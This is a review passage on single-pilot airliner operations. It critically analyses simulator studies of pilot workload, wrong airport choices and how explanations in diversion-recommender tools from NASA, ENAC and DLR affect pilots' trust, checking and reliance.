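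On one flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger while the aircraft was off Portugal. Ten minutes later the passenger was unconscious, and ten minutes after that he was awake and stable. Then a doctor on board diagnosed a heart attack and asked for an immediate landing. Meanwhile the weather at Lisbon, the obvious diversion airport, worsened until the airport closed.

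On the other flight, from Munich to San Francisco, a hydraulic system overheated between Scotland and Iceland. When the captain sat down again, a second system began to lose fluid. The lone pilot had to work through a long series of actions on the aircraft's warning display and then find a runway long enough for a damaged aircraft.

The pilots rated their workload on NASA-TLX scales that ran from 0 to 10. The table gives the median mental demand for the pilot flying. The figures for early and late callers come from the individual ratings that Rutten and colleagues published.

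| Flight | Before the captain resumed duty | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sick passenger, all nine pilots | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Sick passenger, four who called the captain early | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Sick passenger, five who waited for the heart attack | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Hydraulic failure, all nine pilots | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Most pilots found that they could manage the sick passenger alone. The hydraulic failure was much harder, and two pilots gave it the maximum rating of 10. One lone pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first fault, which he later blamed on high workload. Another warning alerted him, and he switched the autopilot back on. Several pilots said that the A350's automation had made the failure manageable and that it would have been far harder to handle in an older Airbus.

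Rutten and colleagues conclude that calling the captain early tended to reduce the lone pilot's workload, though the ratings only partly support this. Pilots who called early had a lower median workload rating while alone, but a higher one after the captain resumed duty, because the heart attack and the diversion were still to come. Calling early therefore seems to have moved the hardest work into the period when two pilots could share it, which is a good reason to call early even if it does not reduce total workload.

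One early caller was an exception. His crew chose Porto Santo, a nearby island airport, and had to descend steeply to reach it. They sent a message asking about medical care there but never checked for a reply. His mental demand was above 8 both before and after the captain's return. A recommender might have shown that the island had limited medical care, or it might have ranked the airport first because it was close.

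Pilots on real flights might also wait longer to call the captain. Some participants said they would have, because waking a captain for a passenger who then recovers is embarrassing and could disrupt the rest schedule. In the simulator, everyone knew beforehand that something would interrupt the captain's rest.

The workload scores have other weaknesses. Many captains ignored the 15-minute rule and started helping, in five of the nine medical flights and six of the nine hydraulic ones, so the "alone" scores include some help. No flight had a normal crew throughout. Ratings also varied widely between pilots, and one pilot scored nearly every demand close to zero on both flights. When individuals differ that much, it is better to have the same pilots fly both alone and in a crew. Hong, Tian and colleagues (2024) did so with 46 pilots, using low-visibility approaches in a Boeing 737 simulator,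 and Faulhaber, in *From Crewed to Single-Pilot Operations*, used 14 pilots and short approaches in an A320 simulator without motion. Such approaches matter for single-pilot operations, but eMCO would always have two pilots at the controls by that stage of the flight.

How overloaded a lone pilot appears also depends on which crew member they are compared with. Gao (2024) had 57 pilots rate low-visibility approaches in both crew roles and in a single-pilot setting. In the A350, once both pilots were back on duty with the sick passenger, the median mental demand was 4.0 for the pilot flying but 2.2 for the pilot monitoring.

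### Choosing the wrong airport

One of the lone pilots on the medical flight decided to divert to Lisbon, overlooking information he had received that the airport was closed. When the captain returned, he did not notice the mistake at first and asked air traffic control for a course to Lisbon. More than five minutes after the captain sat down, the two reviewed the situation together, and the pilot flying realised while explaining his decision that the airport was closed. They went to Faro instead, losing a few minutes.

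In the project's final report, Rutten and colleagues treat this as a sign of how vulnerable decisions are when one pilot makes them alone. It also shows that a second pilot does not automatically catch an error. The captain had missed the earlier messages and at first relied on his colleague's understanding of events. Having to explain the choice aloud seems to have helped. In another crew, a captain who had returned early also picked Lisbon at first, overlooking a notice about the airport.

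Software with current airport data would probably have caught both mistakes, since a computer can easily check a list of airports against closures. But it would not make the pilot explain anything unless someone designed it to do so.

Across both A350 scenarios, the pilot flying made a first choice of airport without the captain in eight of 18 flights, and the crews later changed four of those choices. A changed decision is not always a better one, so this does not establish that half of the solo decisions were poor. Two of the four changes, both after the hydraulic failure, were to London. Three crews had calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, although it still worked, and on those figures only London had a long enough runway. Flying there took about an hour longer, while the display showed a warning to land as soon as possible. Rutten and colleagues could not establish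 whether the crews left out reverse thrust by mistake or to keep a safety margin.

The crews had to enter the failures by hand. A recommender could take them directly from the aircraft and calculate the landing distance at each airport with and without reverse thrust. Several pilots asked for a tool that would suggest airports based on the weather and landing performance. One captain wanted it as a source of ideas other than his own, because FOR-DEC works less well when a pilot uses it alone.

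These results don't establish the rate of wrong decisions, because one wrong airport in nine medical flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 50%. Nine crews can still reveal problems that designers should plan for, which was Rutten and colleagues' only aim.

### An engine fire after a nap

The A320 experiment ended with a simulated engine fire. In the three crews whose solo period the researchers had cut short, air traffic control reported that the destination had closed, the captain woke the first officer, and the fire started three minutes later. By then, the first officers in these crews with usable sleep recordings had been awake for about four minutes. In the other two crews, the first officer had been awake for about an hour when the fire started.

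Crews with a newly woken pilot were about as fast as the others. On average, they pressed the fire button after 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9 for the others, and released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. The warning took them longer to clear, 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, mostly because one crew took 11 minutes. Rutten and colleagues do not consider clearing the warning urgent.

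The final report by Rutten and colleagues describes this as no difference between a fire during eMCO and a fire outside it. However, both groups had two people in the cockpit when the fire began, so the comparison does not show how a pilot would handle a fire alone. One captain came close to doing so because his first officer did not feel fit to act. The captain carried out both pilots' tasks and checked his own work as best he could. He succeeded, but said that it took more effort.

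The first officers had also woken from light sleep in the morning. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably have been worse. In a review of sleep inertia, Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon describe applying the existing laboratory findings to pilots as hypothetical and call for studies in realistic operations. This experiment was such a study, but it was small. The researchers had hoped for ten crews to fly each version, and after ten months of recruiting they had found only five crews, willing to fly one version. They did not pay the pilots, and eMCO is a sensitive subject among pilots.

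The fire drill was also the kind of task least likely to be impaired by sleep inertia, because its steps appear on a screen in order and sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed. Choosing where to land afterwards would have been a harder test, since the researchers had arranged the weather so that no airport was clearly best. However, five crews were too few to analyse their decisions.

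### Keeping a second person on the ground

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center looked for a way to keep some of the second pilot's help without a second pilot on board. Johnson describes a three-year programme, begun in 2012, that explored single-pilot airliners through workshops, analysis and simulations. *Enhanced ground support* describes an arrangement that came from this research.

Under the proposal, automation would do much of the monitoring and checking. Ground staff would follow the flight more closely than dispatchers do now and help the pilot assess anything unusual. When the workload or risk was especially high, a pilot on the ground could step in as first officer. Someone on the ground, already awake, could have asked the A350 pilot why he was going to Lisbon. But that person would start out knowing less about the flight than the pilot does, and might be following several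 other aircraft. To help in a diversion, they would need a quick way to compare airports, and NASA adapted its landing planner to provide one.

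## NASA's simulations of a diversion recommender used from the ground

*Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, reviews six simulator experiments in which NASA developed tools for ground operators. Most of the results appeared between 2014 and 2018. This early work used NASA's landing planner as the recommender.

NASA introduced the planner in the second experiment. Eighteen crews flew with the captain in a simulator and the first officer at a ground station. The first officer also had to reroute other flights around storms, but stopped when the captain asked for help. Battiste and colleagues concluded that an operator helping an aircraft in trouble should hand over all other flights, as airline dispatchers often do now. Someone has to be free to take those flights, which reduces the saving from removing the second pilot.

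The third experiment tested whether an operator's prior knowledge of the flight affects performance. In some runs, the operator had been following the aircraft as a dispatcher before anything went wrong. In others, the operator took it over with little more than a message that it needed help. Battiste and colleagues found no difference in performance and concluded that operators with the right displays can catch up fairly quickly. The result is mildly reassuring about operators who join a flight late, though it doesn't prove that the two arrangements are equally good.

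### What 35 pilots thought of the planner

The operators in the third experiment were 35 airline pilots. Dao and colleagues collected opinions about the planner as an informal addition to the main study. In each emergency, such as a fire in a wheel well, the operator called up the planner's list and discussed the options with the pilot on board, an experienced airline pilot working for the researchers. The operators filled in a questionnaire after each of their six trials, giving 210 responses to each question.

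| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did you look at any other airport or runway before accepting the top one? | Yes on over 80% of trials |
| Did you understand why the planner chose the top one? | Yes on 73% |
| Did you later change the recommended route? | No on 74% |
| Did the planner make the emergency easier to handle? | Agreed on 40%, strongly agreed on 20% |
| Could you have chosen as easily without it? | Yes on 43%, no answer on 39% |

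These answers were mostly favourable, and several pilots called the planner a good tool or a good starting point. Their main complaint was that it did not explain its ranking. One had "no clue why the recommendations were picked", and another wanted to know why the planner had passed over the closest airport.

The answers are weaker evidence about trust, because the script had the pilot on board eventually order a diversion to the top-ranked runway, whatever the operator thought of it. Dao and colleagues still infer a reasonable amount of trust from how few alternatives the operators examined, but an operator who has to take the top option in the end has little reason to keep looking. The figures also don't quite match the description of one alternative as typical, since 43% of the operators who looked further examined only one other option and the rest examined two or more.

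Dao and colleagues also suggest that the operators' trust may have been calibrated, since they rarely accepted the top option without looking at another. But the questionnaire did not separate good recommendations from poor ones, so it doesn't show whether the operators checked more when the planner was likely to be wrong. The 74% who kept the recommended route were partly following the script.

The figure for understanding has a different weakness. Operators explained the top choice by ticking reasons on a list, and most of those reasons matched factors in the planner's model, so an experienced pilot could tick "weather" or "runway length" without learning anything from the display. Some operators added their own reasons, including familiarity with the airport, which the planner did not consider. They may have been explaining why they liked the airport rather than why the planner ranked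 it first.

The missing answers matter most for the question of whether operators needed the planner at all. Operators said they could easily have chosen without it on 43% of trials, gave some other answer on about 18%, and gave no answer on 39%. Dao and colleagues read the blanks as a sign that operators were not fully confident of doing as well alone. However, operators said they could easily have chosen without the planner on about 70% of the trials they answered, and the figure would be 82% of all trials if the blanks also meant yes. Few people skipped the other questions, so the blanks probably have some specific cause, but it could be the wording. The question asked whether it would be easy to "generate and choose the top recommendation" without the planner, which is confusing because only the planner makes that recommendation.

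Every operator had the planner on every trial, so the 60% who agreed that it helped had no trials without it to compare. Dao and colleagues present the study as exploratory, and it helped guide the planner's redesign. They added adjustable weights to the next version, and other researchers in the programme tested whether explanations would help.

### Six aircraft and three kinds of explanation

Sadler and colleagues ran the most informative of these tests in 2016. Twelve airline pilots, eleven of them with more than 10,000 hours of experience, acted as ground operators. In each scenario they had to find new airports for six aircraft under time pressure. They made these decisions alone, but a real operator would need the agreement of the pilot on board and air traffic control.

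Each pilot handled 36 diversions over six scenarios, for a total of 432 across all pilots. The advice took three forms, each used in two scenarios: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a percentage chance of landing at the first attempt, and the recommendation with both that percentage and written reasons. The pilots could always look up the weather reports and airport charts themselves.

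Sadler and colleagues also varied how good the options were. In every scenario, three aircraft, which they called low-risk, had a runway with at least an 80% chance of landing on the first attempt. For the other three, which they called high-risk, the best chance was between 40% and 65%.

After using each version, pilots rated their agreement with seven statements, such as that they could depend on the planner when the task was hard. Trust was lowest without an explanation and highest with written reasons. If explanations had no effect, differences between the three versions at least this large, relative to the remaining scatter in the ratings, would turn up about 2.5% of the time (F(2,22) = 4.39).

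The ground station also logged the pilots' actions. Sadler and colleagues counted a recommendation as checked if the pilot opened the recommended airport's weather broadcast or approach chart. They counted a pilot as exploring if the pilot asked about any other airport.

| Behaviour | Recommendation only | With a percentage, or a percentage and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the data, low-risk aircraft | 62% | 28–34% |
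| Checked the data, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
| Explored other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Explored other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

The falls in checking (p = 0.015) and in exploring for low-risk aircraft (p = 0.018) were both statistically significant. For both behaviours, the percentage alone had about as much effect as the percentage with reasons. Sadler and colleagues conclude that the written reasons had little or no influence on these decisions, even though trust ratings were highest when the reasons were present. A designer who looked only at the ratings might overestimate how much pilots used the text.

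For high-risk aircraft, pilots checked the data less often when they had a percentage, but they still looked for a better airport about three-quarters of the time. Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots believed the planner's estimate of the risk but doubted that it had found the best option. Alternatively, pilots who were short of time may have spent it on the aircraft that seemed to need it. The planner had calculated that there was no better option, so a display that also showed the percentage for the second-best runway might have prevented some of the searching.

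When the planner showed no percentage, pilots treated the two groups of aircraft almost identically. They had all the underlying data but did not check or explore more for the aircraft that the planner rated as risky. Sadler and colleagues take this to mean that pilots were insensitive to the risk until the planner displayed it, which would be a good reason to display it. However, the percentages came from a rough model, and some pilots may have judged the same weather and runways to be less dangerous than the model did.

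### Did explanations make pilots follow the advice?

The effect of explanations on pilots' agreement with the planner was not statistically significant (p > 0.10), although Sadler and colleagues report in their abstract and conclusion that pilots agreed more when the planner explained its recommendations. Pilots took the recommended runway between 73% and 95% of the time, depending on the condition, so there was not much room for an increase.

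The number of pilots who followed every recommendation showed a less consistent pattern. For low-risk aircraft, five of the 12 pilots did so with no explanation, eight with a percentage and seven with written reasons. For high-risk aircraft, the numbers were five, six and two. Pilots may have been more willing to overrule the planner when it explained the problems with its own best option. That would be useful, but a change from five pilots to two could easily be due to chance.

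The level of risk had a significant effect on agreement (p = 0.046). Agreement was higher for high-risk aircraft according to the paper's results section, but lower according to its discussion. The percentages, 79–95% for low-risk aircraft and 73–86% for high-risk ones, fit the discussion.

The experiment could not show whether pilots matched their trust to the quality of the planner's advice, because that quality did not vary. The recommended runway was always the best one by the planner's calculation, for both groups of aircraft. Pilots relaxed when the planner reported a good chance of landing and looked harder when it reported a poor one, but they were adjusting to how bad the situation was. A runway with a 55% chance may be the right recommendation if every other runway is worse.

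For the same reason, the drop in checking cannot count as over-reliance. Checking less saves time but lets an error through when the planner is wrong. With an explanation on the screen, pilots opened neither the weather broadcast nor the chart for about two-thirds of the low-risk aircraft. If one of those recommendations had been based on an out-of-date weather report, most pilots would have missed an obvious chance to notice. Sadler and colleagues did not include such a case. They also did not have independent experts judge the runways that pilots chose over the planner's, so it is unclear whether those pilots were making mistakes or correcting them.

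Checking was also slow because pilots had to go through several menus to find a weather broadcast and an approach chart. Many asked for both to appear automatically with the recommendation. Some of the drop in checking may therefore reflect this effort, and a better display might increase checking without any change in trust. In the interviews, one pilot suggested that the planner make decisions in effectively the way it already did, which he had not realised even after using the fullest explanations.

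### An earlier test with slides

A simpler experiment gives the trust result some support. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, showed 12 airline pilots the planner's output on linked PowerPoint slides. The pilots considered one flight at a time, as its pilot, with no time limit. They ranked possible runways, listed in random order, and rated the safety of each.

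As in the later experiment, one version showed no evaluation from the planner, the second showed a percentage, and the third added written reasons. Trust again rose with the amount of explanation (F(2,22) = 4.92), though only the difference between the first and third versions was significant. All 12 pilots preferred the third version, and one said it had helped him catch something he would otherwise have missed.

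In three of the six scenarios, the pilots had information that the planner lacked, such as a passenger's serious illness. Ho and colleagues compared each pilot's ranking with the planner's using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Information | No evaluation | Percentage | Percentage and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and planner had the same facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
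| Planner lacked a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Ideally, explanations would raise agreement in the first row but not in the second. The percentage had roughly this effect, but the written reasons seem to have raised agreement in both rows. Ho and colleagues suggest the reasons may have been too convincing and drawn pilots towards a ranking they should have rejected. The increase in the second row was not significant, and differences between the scenarios could also explain it. Still, this is the programme's only evidence on whether its explanations might encourage over-reliance, and it gives some cause for concern.

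Workload was lowest with the percentage alone, though that difference was not significant either. Ho and colleagues suggest that pilots relied on the number instead of working through the other information.

*Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the trust ratings from the 2016 experiment and reports the same F value, so it is not a third experiment. It reports 13 pilots, whereas Sadler and colleagues report 12. Pilots gave the version without an explanation lower ratings when they had already used one of the other two. Part of the gap in trust may therefore come from losing an explanation, and a pilot who had only ever used the version without one might rate it higher.

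The finding that explanations raise trust comes from two experiments by overlapping teams, each with about a dozen pilots. The second experiment repeated the first within the same programme, but with the same people, the same planner and most of the same trust questions. Only the 2016 experiment recorded how often pilots checked the data or looked at other airports. NASA's later comparisons did not test the effect of explanations alone, because they changed several features of the ground station at once.

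### Treating the planner as a teammate

The same complaint about unexplained rankings led to those comparisons. In the fourth experiment that Battiste and colleagues describe, five dispatchers and five pilots used a station that monitored a fleet of aircraft and raised alerts. The participants liked the station, and one praised the fact that they could check the planner's advice against the weather broadcast. Another could not tell whether the planner prioritized weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement.

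NASA responded with an approach it called human-autonomy teaming, in which software works with a person somewhat as a good colleague would. It borrowed the idea from crew resource management, the teamwork training that airlines give their pilots. The main additions to the ground station were the table of factors, the adjustable weights, and an electronic checklist that divided tasks between the operator and the software.

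Brandt and colleagues compared this station with one that lacked the teaming features. Their six participants were four airline dispatchers, with a median of 11 years in the job, and two pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant ran one 50-minute session at each station, following up to 30 aircraft and handling about six diversions per session. The planner made recommendations in both sessions. Participants then rated several statements from 1 to 9.

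| Statement | With teaming features | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would rely on the recommendation without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | 0.41 |
| I would rely on the planner in a very hard, urgent task | 8.00 | 7.33 | 0.24 |
| The recommended diversions were acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| I am confident the recommended diversions were appropriate | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0.17 |
| I am confident the diversions I chose were appropriate | 7.83 | 6.33 | 0.01 |

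All five average ratings were better with the teaming features, but only the last difference, in participants' confidence in their own choices, is statistically significant. More confidence is an improvement only if the choices were also better, and Brandt and colleagues do not report whether they were. With six participants, the experiment could have missed a real effect on the other ratings.

Participants strongly preferred the station with the teaming features, with an average rating of 8.5 on a scale where 9 meant a complete preference. They also rated the usefulness of the adjustable weights at 8.33. But the score for relying on a recommendation without hesitation was close to the middle of the scale, and one participant thought the planner still "needs some TLC to be trusted". It seems reasonable to want to use a tool at this stage of development but hesitate to rely on it.

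In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues found that, with the teaming features, the same six participants reported lower workload during the sessions but took longer over each change of flight plan.

| Average per flight-plan change | With teaming features | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 101 seconds | 64 seconds | 0.026 |
| Time looking at the planner | 54 seconds | 28 seconds | 0.009 |
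| Time looking at the traffic and weather map | 38 seconds | 21 seconds | 0.10 |
| Time looking at other displays | 10 seconds | 16 seconds | 0.06 |

The extra 37 seconds would matter little for most medical diversions but could matter with a fire on board. Strybel and colleagues asked whether the extra time led to better decisions but did not measure decision quality. The participants may have thought more carefully about the options or just had more to read.

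The last row of the table may be a concern because participants seem to have spent less time on the charts and flight instruments, which they could have used to verify the planner's advice. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, and some of the information they needed had moved to the planner's display. Even so, spending longer on the planner's reasons does not replace checking its advice against an independent source.

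Five of the six participants changed the weight for distance when an aircraft had a lavatory fire, presumably because they wanted it on the ground sooner than the preset weights implied. This suggests that the preset weights for a lavatory fire needed improvement. Only one participant changed any weights for the medical emergency, and only one did for the wheel-well fire. For most events other than the lavatory fire, operators therefore saw the ranking produced by the designers' preset weights.

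Brandt and colleagues describe written reasons as available in both sessions, but Strybel and colleagues show them only in the session with teaming features. If Strybel and colleagues are right, the comparison mixes the effect of written reasons with the effects of the weights, the table of factors and the checklist. Either way, the comparison cannot show which feature made the difference.

### From the ground station to the cockpit

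In the sixth experiment, NASA and its partners put the teaming features on a tablet in a cockpit simulator. Twelve airline pilots, each flying alone with support from the ground, dealt with three problems using the features and three without them. Cover, Reichlen and colleagues report in *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming* that the pilots were in favour of the features. Battiste and colleagues also report a significant preference for them, but no difference in ratings of trust, workload or situation awareness.

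This is hard to reconcile with the abstract of the same review, where Battiste and colleagues write that the teaming features produce more trust when it is appropriate and less when it is not. The cockpit experiment found no change in trust, and the ground experiments did not compare trust in good and bad advice. Ground operators reported lower workload, but the cockpit ratings showed no such reduction. One likely reason is that the ground operators were watching up to 30 aircraft, so alerts and checklists could save them a good deal of work, whereas a pilot has only one aircraft to watch but also has to fly it.

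The cockpit pilots were also less willing to take the planner's first choice when the problem was serious. In the most severe emergencies, four of the 12 pilots accepted the top-ranked option with the teaming features, and four rejected every option. Without those features, six accepted the top-ranked option and three rejected every option. These acceptance rates are not directly comparable with the 73–95% that Sadler and colleagues found on the ground, because the scenarios differed. But they suggest that a pilot alone in an emergency may not treat a recommendation the way an operator at a desk does.

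## Simulator and flight trials of cockpit assistants

A lone pilot has to fly the aircraft while reading any advice, so a cockpit assistant can add to the workload it is meant to reduce. Trials have therefore focused on workload, ease of use and whether pilots would accept the system, and have seldom counted errors.

Cockpit assistants date back to around 1990, when German researchers built one for pilots flying alone on instruments. It led to the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY). Harris groups CASSY with other 1990s systems that compared the pilot's inputs with the state of the aircraft and its surroundings to detect when a flight was departing from the software's predictions. The pilot monitoring in a two-person crew does similar cross-checking. Harris thinks these systems had limited success, mostly because of the computers of the time. Newer diversion assistants mostly supply information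 without this checking, and pilots have noticed that it is missing.

### A rerouting assistant in an A320 simulator

Bejarano and colleagues tested their HARVIS assistant, which combines learned models with a path search, in an A320 research simulator at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse. Eight professional pilots, averaging about 5,500 flying hours, took part. Four had flown as captains and four only as first officers. The assistant ran on a tablet to the pilot's left.

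Each pilot dealt with two emergencies on a flight from Málaga to Munich. In the first, the assistant detected an engine failure. In the second, a passenger fell ill, and the pilot told the assistant and asked it for places to land. The trial ended when the pilot chose an airport, so it did not include the approach and landing.

Pilots took an average of 4 minutes 37 seconds to choose after the engine failure and 3 minutes 37 seconds in the medical emergency. Bejarano and colleagues consider this quick because pilots normally have to ask air traffic control or the airline for weather and airport details one item at a time. That is plausible, but they report no flights without the assistant, so the trial does not show how much time it saved.

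The study's best evidence that the assistant helped comes from the pilots' answers to a question afterwards. Only three of the eight could say where they would have gone without the assistant, and those three already knew the nearby airports. The other five said they would have needed more information from air traffic control or the airline, so the assistant seems to have given them facts they would otherwise have had to request.

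Few pilots followed the assistant's ranking. Bejarano and colleagues describe six of the choices made after the engine failure, and only one was the assistant's first option. Two pilots took the second and third options because the runways were longer. Two flew further, to airports they knew that had maintenance hangars, and one preferred to continue until he reached a large airport. With the sick passenger, four of the eight pilots chose a more distant large airport because they expected better medical help there. Nobody scored these choices against a standard, so it is unclear whether the pilots improved on the ranking or passed over good advice.

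All eight pilots in the study by Bejarano and colleagues called the assistant useful, and seven said they would use it in service. The eighth liked the idea but not the design. The pilots' main complaint was that the assistant showed too much data, which added to their workload. They wanted a shorter list of airports, and half wanted a more visual display, such as a map. The researchers judged workload using a questionnaire, a debriefing and observers, and concluded that the interface needs more work before it brings a benefit.

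The pilots also said the assistant could process more information than a colleague acting as pilot monitoring, and faster, but did not interpret it or challenge their reasons for choosing an airport. The A350 pilot who chose Lisbon after it had closed noticed his mistake only when he explained the choice to his captain, and the ENAC assistant would not have asked him for an explanation. The assistant also had no information about closed runways, so it might have missed the closure too. Bejarano and colleagues want to add this information.

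### Explanations in the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, which began as a tool for ranking airports after a technical failure. It rates each airport on distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations, and pilots can open a page with the details behind each rating.

Ternus (2024) extended the system to ordinary flights in a master's thesis, *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*. Ternus argues that pilots who met the system only in rare emergencies would have little basis for knowing when to trust it. The new version shows the flight as a timeline and adds messages about conditions ahead, sorted into information, notifications and warnings. It also lists the nearest alternate airports.

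Ternus tested the system with 18 Airbus pilots, mostly first officers, in a DLR simulator that reproduces the cockpit on flat screens. Nine of the pilots could open two explanatory pages. One page gave details of a message, including the source of the data and the system's confidence, and the second gave the facts behind an airport's status. The other nine pilots had the same system without these pages. Ternus matched the groups by age and attitude to AI.

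Each pilot worked through two flights to Munich. On one, the system reported a strong crosswind and, 15 nautical miles later, warned that it exceeded the company's landing limit. Most pilots continued while preparing for a possible diversion, but three decided to divert. On the other flight, snow closed one runway and then threatened both. The prototype had no working AI. Ternus wrote its messages by hand with help from pilots and an engineer, so the trial tested the display, not the quality of the advice.

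The table gives the average ratings after the first and second flights. The System Usability Scale is a standard set of ten statements that gives a score from 0 to 100, and scores above 68 are better than average.

| Rating | With explanatory pages | Without |
|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale (0–100) | 75.3, then 77.2 | 73.3, then 76.1 |
| Trust in the system, general questionnaire (1–5) | 3.37, then 3.43 | 3.24, then 3.26 |
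| Trust in the system, air traffic questionnaire (seven points) | 4.50, then 4.67 | 4.04, then 4.37 |
| "Enough information to trust the system adequately" (1–5) | 3.11, then 3.78 | 2.67, then 2.67 |

Both groups found the system easy to use. The group with explanations gave slightly higher trust ratings, but the difference was significant only on the last trust question after the second flight. Ternus asked roughly 40 trust questions after each flight, so chance could easily produce one significant result, but this one fits how the pilots behaved. Most of those without the explanation pages clicked on the airport's status to look for more information, though nobody had told them they could, and four asked where the data came from.

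The comparison was also weaker than it appears, because several pilots in the group with explanations forgot that they could click on a message to see the details until they were reminded. Their ratings were therefore based partly on using the system without reading its explanations.

Explanations raised trust among NASA's ground operators, who each used every version. Ternus's pilots each used only one, so those without explanations had no fuller version to compare theirs with, which may be why that study detected no effect on trust. Alternatively, explanations may have a modest effect that groups of nine are too small to detect.

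In interviews, the pilots were more positive about explanations than the scores suggest. Those who had the pages found them helpful and especially valued seeing the source of the data. They were unsure how to use the confidence level. Several said they could learn what a given level meant only through experience with the system, which supports Ternus's case for everyday use.

Sixteen of the 18 pilots said they would like to use the system regularly, and 13 said they trusted it. Ternus did not measure workload or count errors, and the system is not specifically for lone pilots. Some participants opposed letting one pilot filter out messages, because a colleague sharing the display would not see them.

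### The Virtual Co-Pilot

DLR's Virtual Co-Pilot is aimed more directly at single-pilot operations. In interviews, pilots welcomed help with diagnosing a failure and then working through the FOR-DEC decision procedure, and DLR conceived the assistant to support both steps. The pilot still makes the final decision. DLR intends the same functions to be useful to a normal two-pilot crew, even if single-pilot airliners never enter service.

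One part of this work is a tool for choosing an alternate airport. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, describe how it ranks airports on five factors with equal weights: the runway left over after stopping, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind and forecast thunderstorms. The method, called TOPSIS, imagines one airport with the best value on every factor and another with the worst. In its usual form, the score of a real airport is

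distance from the worst ÷ (distance from the worst + distance from the best),

where "distance" means how far apart the two sets of values are. The score runs from 0 to 1. Because the best and worst values come from the airports on the list, removing one airport can change the scores of the others.

Equal weights are questionable when a failure makes one factor decisive. The tool partly deals with this by recalculating the stopping distance for the failure and marking in red any runway that is too short, has a crosswind above the limit, or has weather too poor for the approach.

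Fourteen pilots, most of them captains, tried the tool by video call. They had an average of 15,600 flying hours. In the first exercise, the rudder jammed on a flight from Stockholm to Rome, on a windy day over Germany. With the rudder jammed, the aircraft could land only in crosswinds of up to 15 knots. In the second, an aircraft flying from Marseille to Stavanger lost one of its hydraulic systems over the North Sea. The pilot could lower the landing gear but not raise it again, so after an abandoned landing the aircraft would burn much more fuel and could not go far. Choosing an airport would therefore commit the pilot to one region.

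The pilots rated most of the features favourably, and 11 of the 14 approved of the tool's support in the second exercise. They were less keen on a view that compared airports with coloured bars. Four said the bars were hard to interpret because each bar's height depended on the largest value on the screen. Thirteen said the filter for airports used by their airline did not cover what an airline needs. They suggested adding maintenance, medical care, ground handling for the aircraft type, and a second independent runway in case one closed.

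These suggestions from people who know the job are useful, but the study provides little evidence about performance. The pilots could not operate the tool themselves during the call, so their ratings of its ease of use are less reliable. They had no aircraft to fly and no radio to answer, and neither failure was urgent. Paul and colleagues did not measure workload, decision time or errors, and they suggest a simulator study as a next step.

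DLR has also tested the Virtual Co-Pilot in simulated flights. Military Aerospace's *German Aerospace Center tests support systems for single- and two-pilot cockpits* (2025) reports that 14 captains and first officers from European airlines tried it and a second concept, the Remote Co-Pilot, in demanding situations. DLR used the trials to assess whether single-pilot operations are feasible as well.

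### Handing tasks to an automated teammate

A recommender leaves the pilot to carry out the decision. Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa studied an automated teammate that would also do some of that work. Their Playbook interface, named after the books of set moves used in team sports, lets a pilot call up a "play" and change it as needed. In a diversion, for example, a pilot might call a play that divided the tasks of getting a clearance, entering the route and preparing for the approach.

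Twenty pilots tried the interface in a flight simulator with a prototype single-pilot cockpit and liked it as a way of working with the teammate. *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies*, a later summary by Tokadlı and Dorneich, reports that the pilots were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible and found themselves becoming supervisors. They used the interface to follow what the teammate was doing and why.

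The pilots did not think their workload would rise much compared with flying in a crew of two. This is encouraging because they know two-pilot flying well, but it is an opinion rather than a measured comparison. A pilot who has handed over most of the tasks must also notice when the teammate does one badly, and after a long quiet stretch that may be harder than doing the task.

Some pilots had a higher opinion of automated teammates after the session, but they still preferred a human co-pilot. Like the pilots at ENAC, they wanted the system to be more involved in decisions.

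### Recent European projects

The European project DARWIN ran from June 2023 to May 2026. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *DARWIN* page, the project's digital assistants were meant to make single-pilot flights at least as safe as flights with a full crew, with no more workload.

In June and July 2025, 19 commercial pilots tested one of the project's ideas, a "teaming display", in the DLR simulator that Ternus had used. The display lists the current tasks and assigns each one to the pilot or the automation, partly according to how well the pilot is performing (DLR, 2025). In the less automated of the two versions tested, the pilot had to approve every reassignment, and the display offered several solutions when a decision was needed. The more automated version reassigned tasks itself and offered one solution, which the pilot could accept or reject.

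The second version is less work for a busy pilot but gives the pilot less to compare the advice with, so results on how pilots chose in each version would be valuable. The researchers recorded eye movements, task decisions, workload and situation awareness in four scenarios, with and without the display. DLR's first announcement reported only that the display can support pilots in reduced-crew operations, and gave no scores. The study could show whether the display helps, but not whether a pilot using it performs as well as a two-person crew, which was DARWIN's target.

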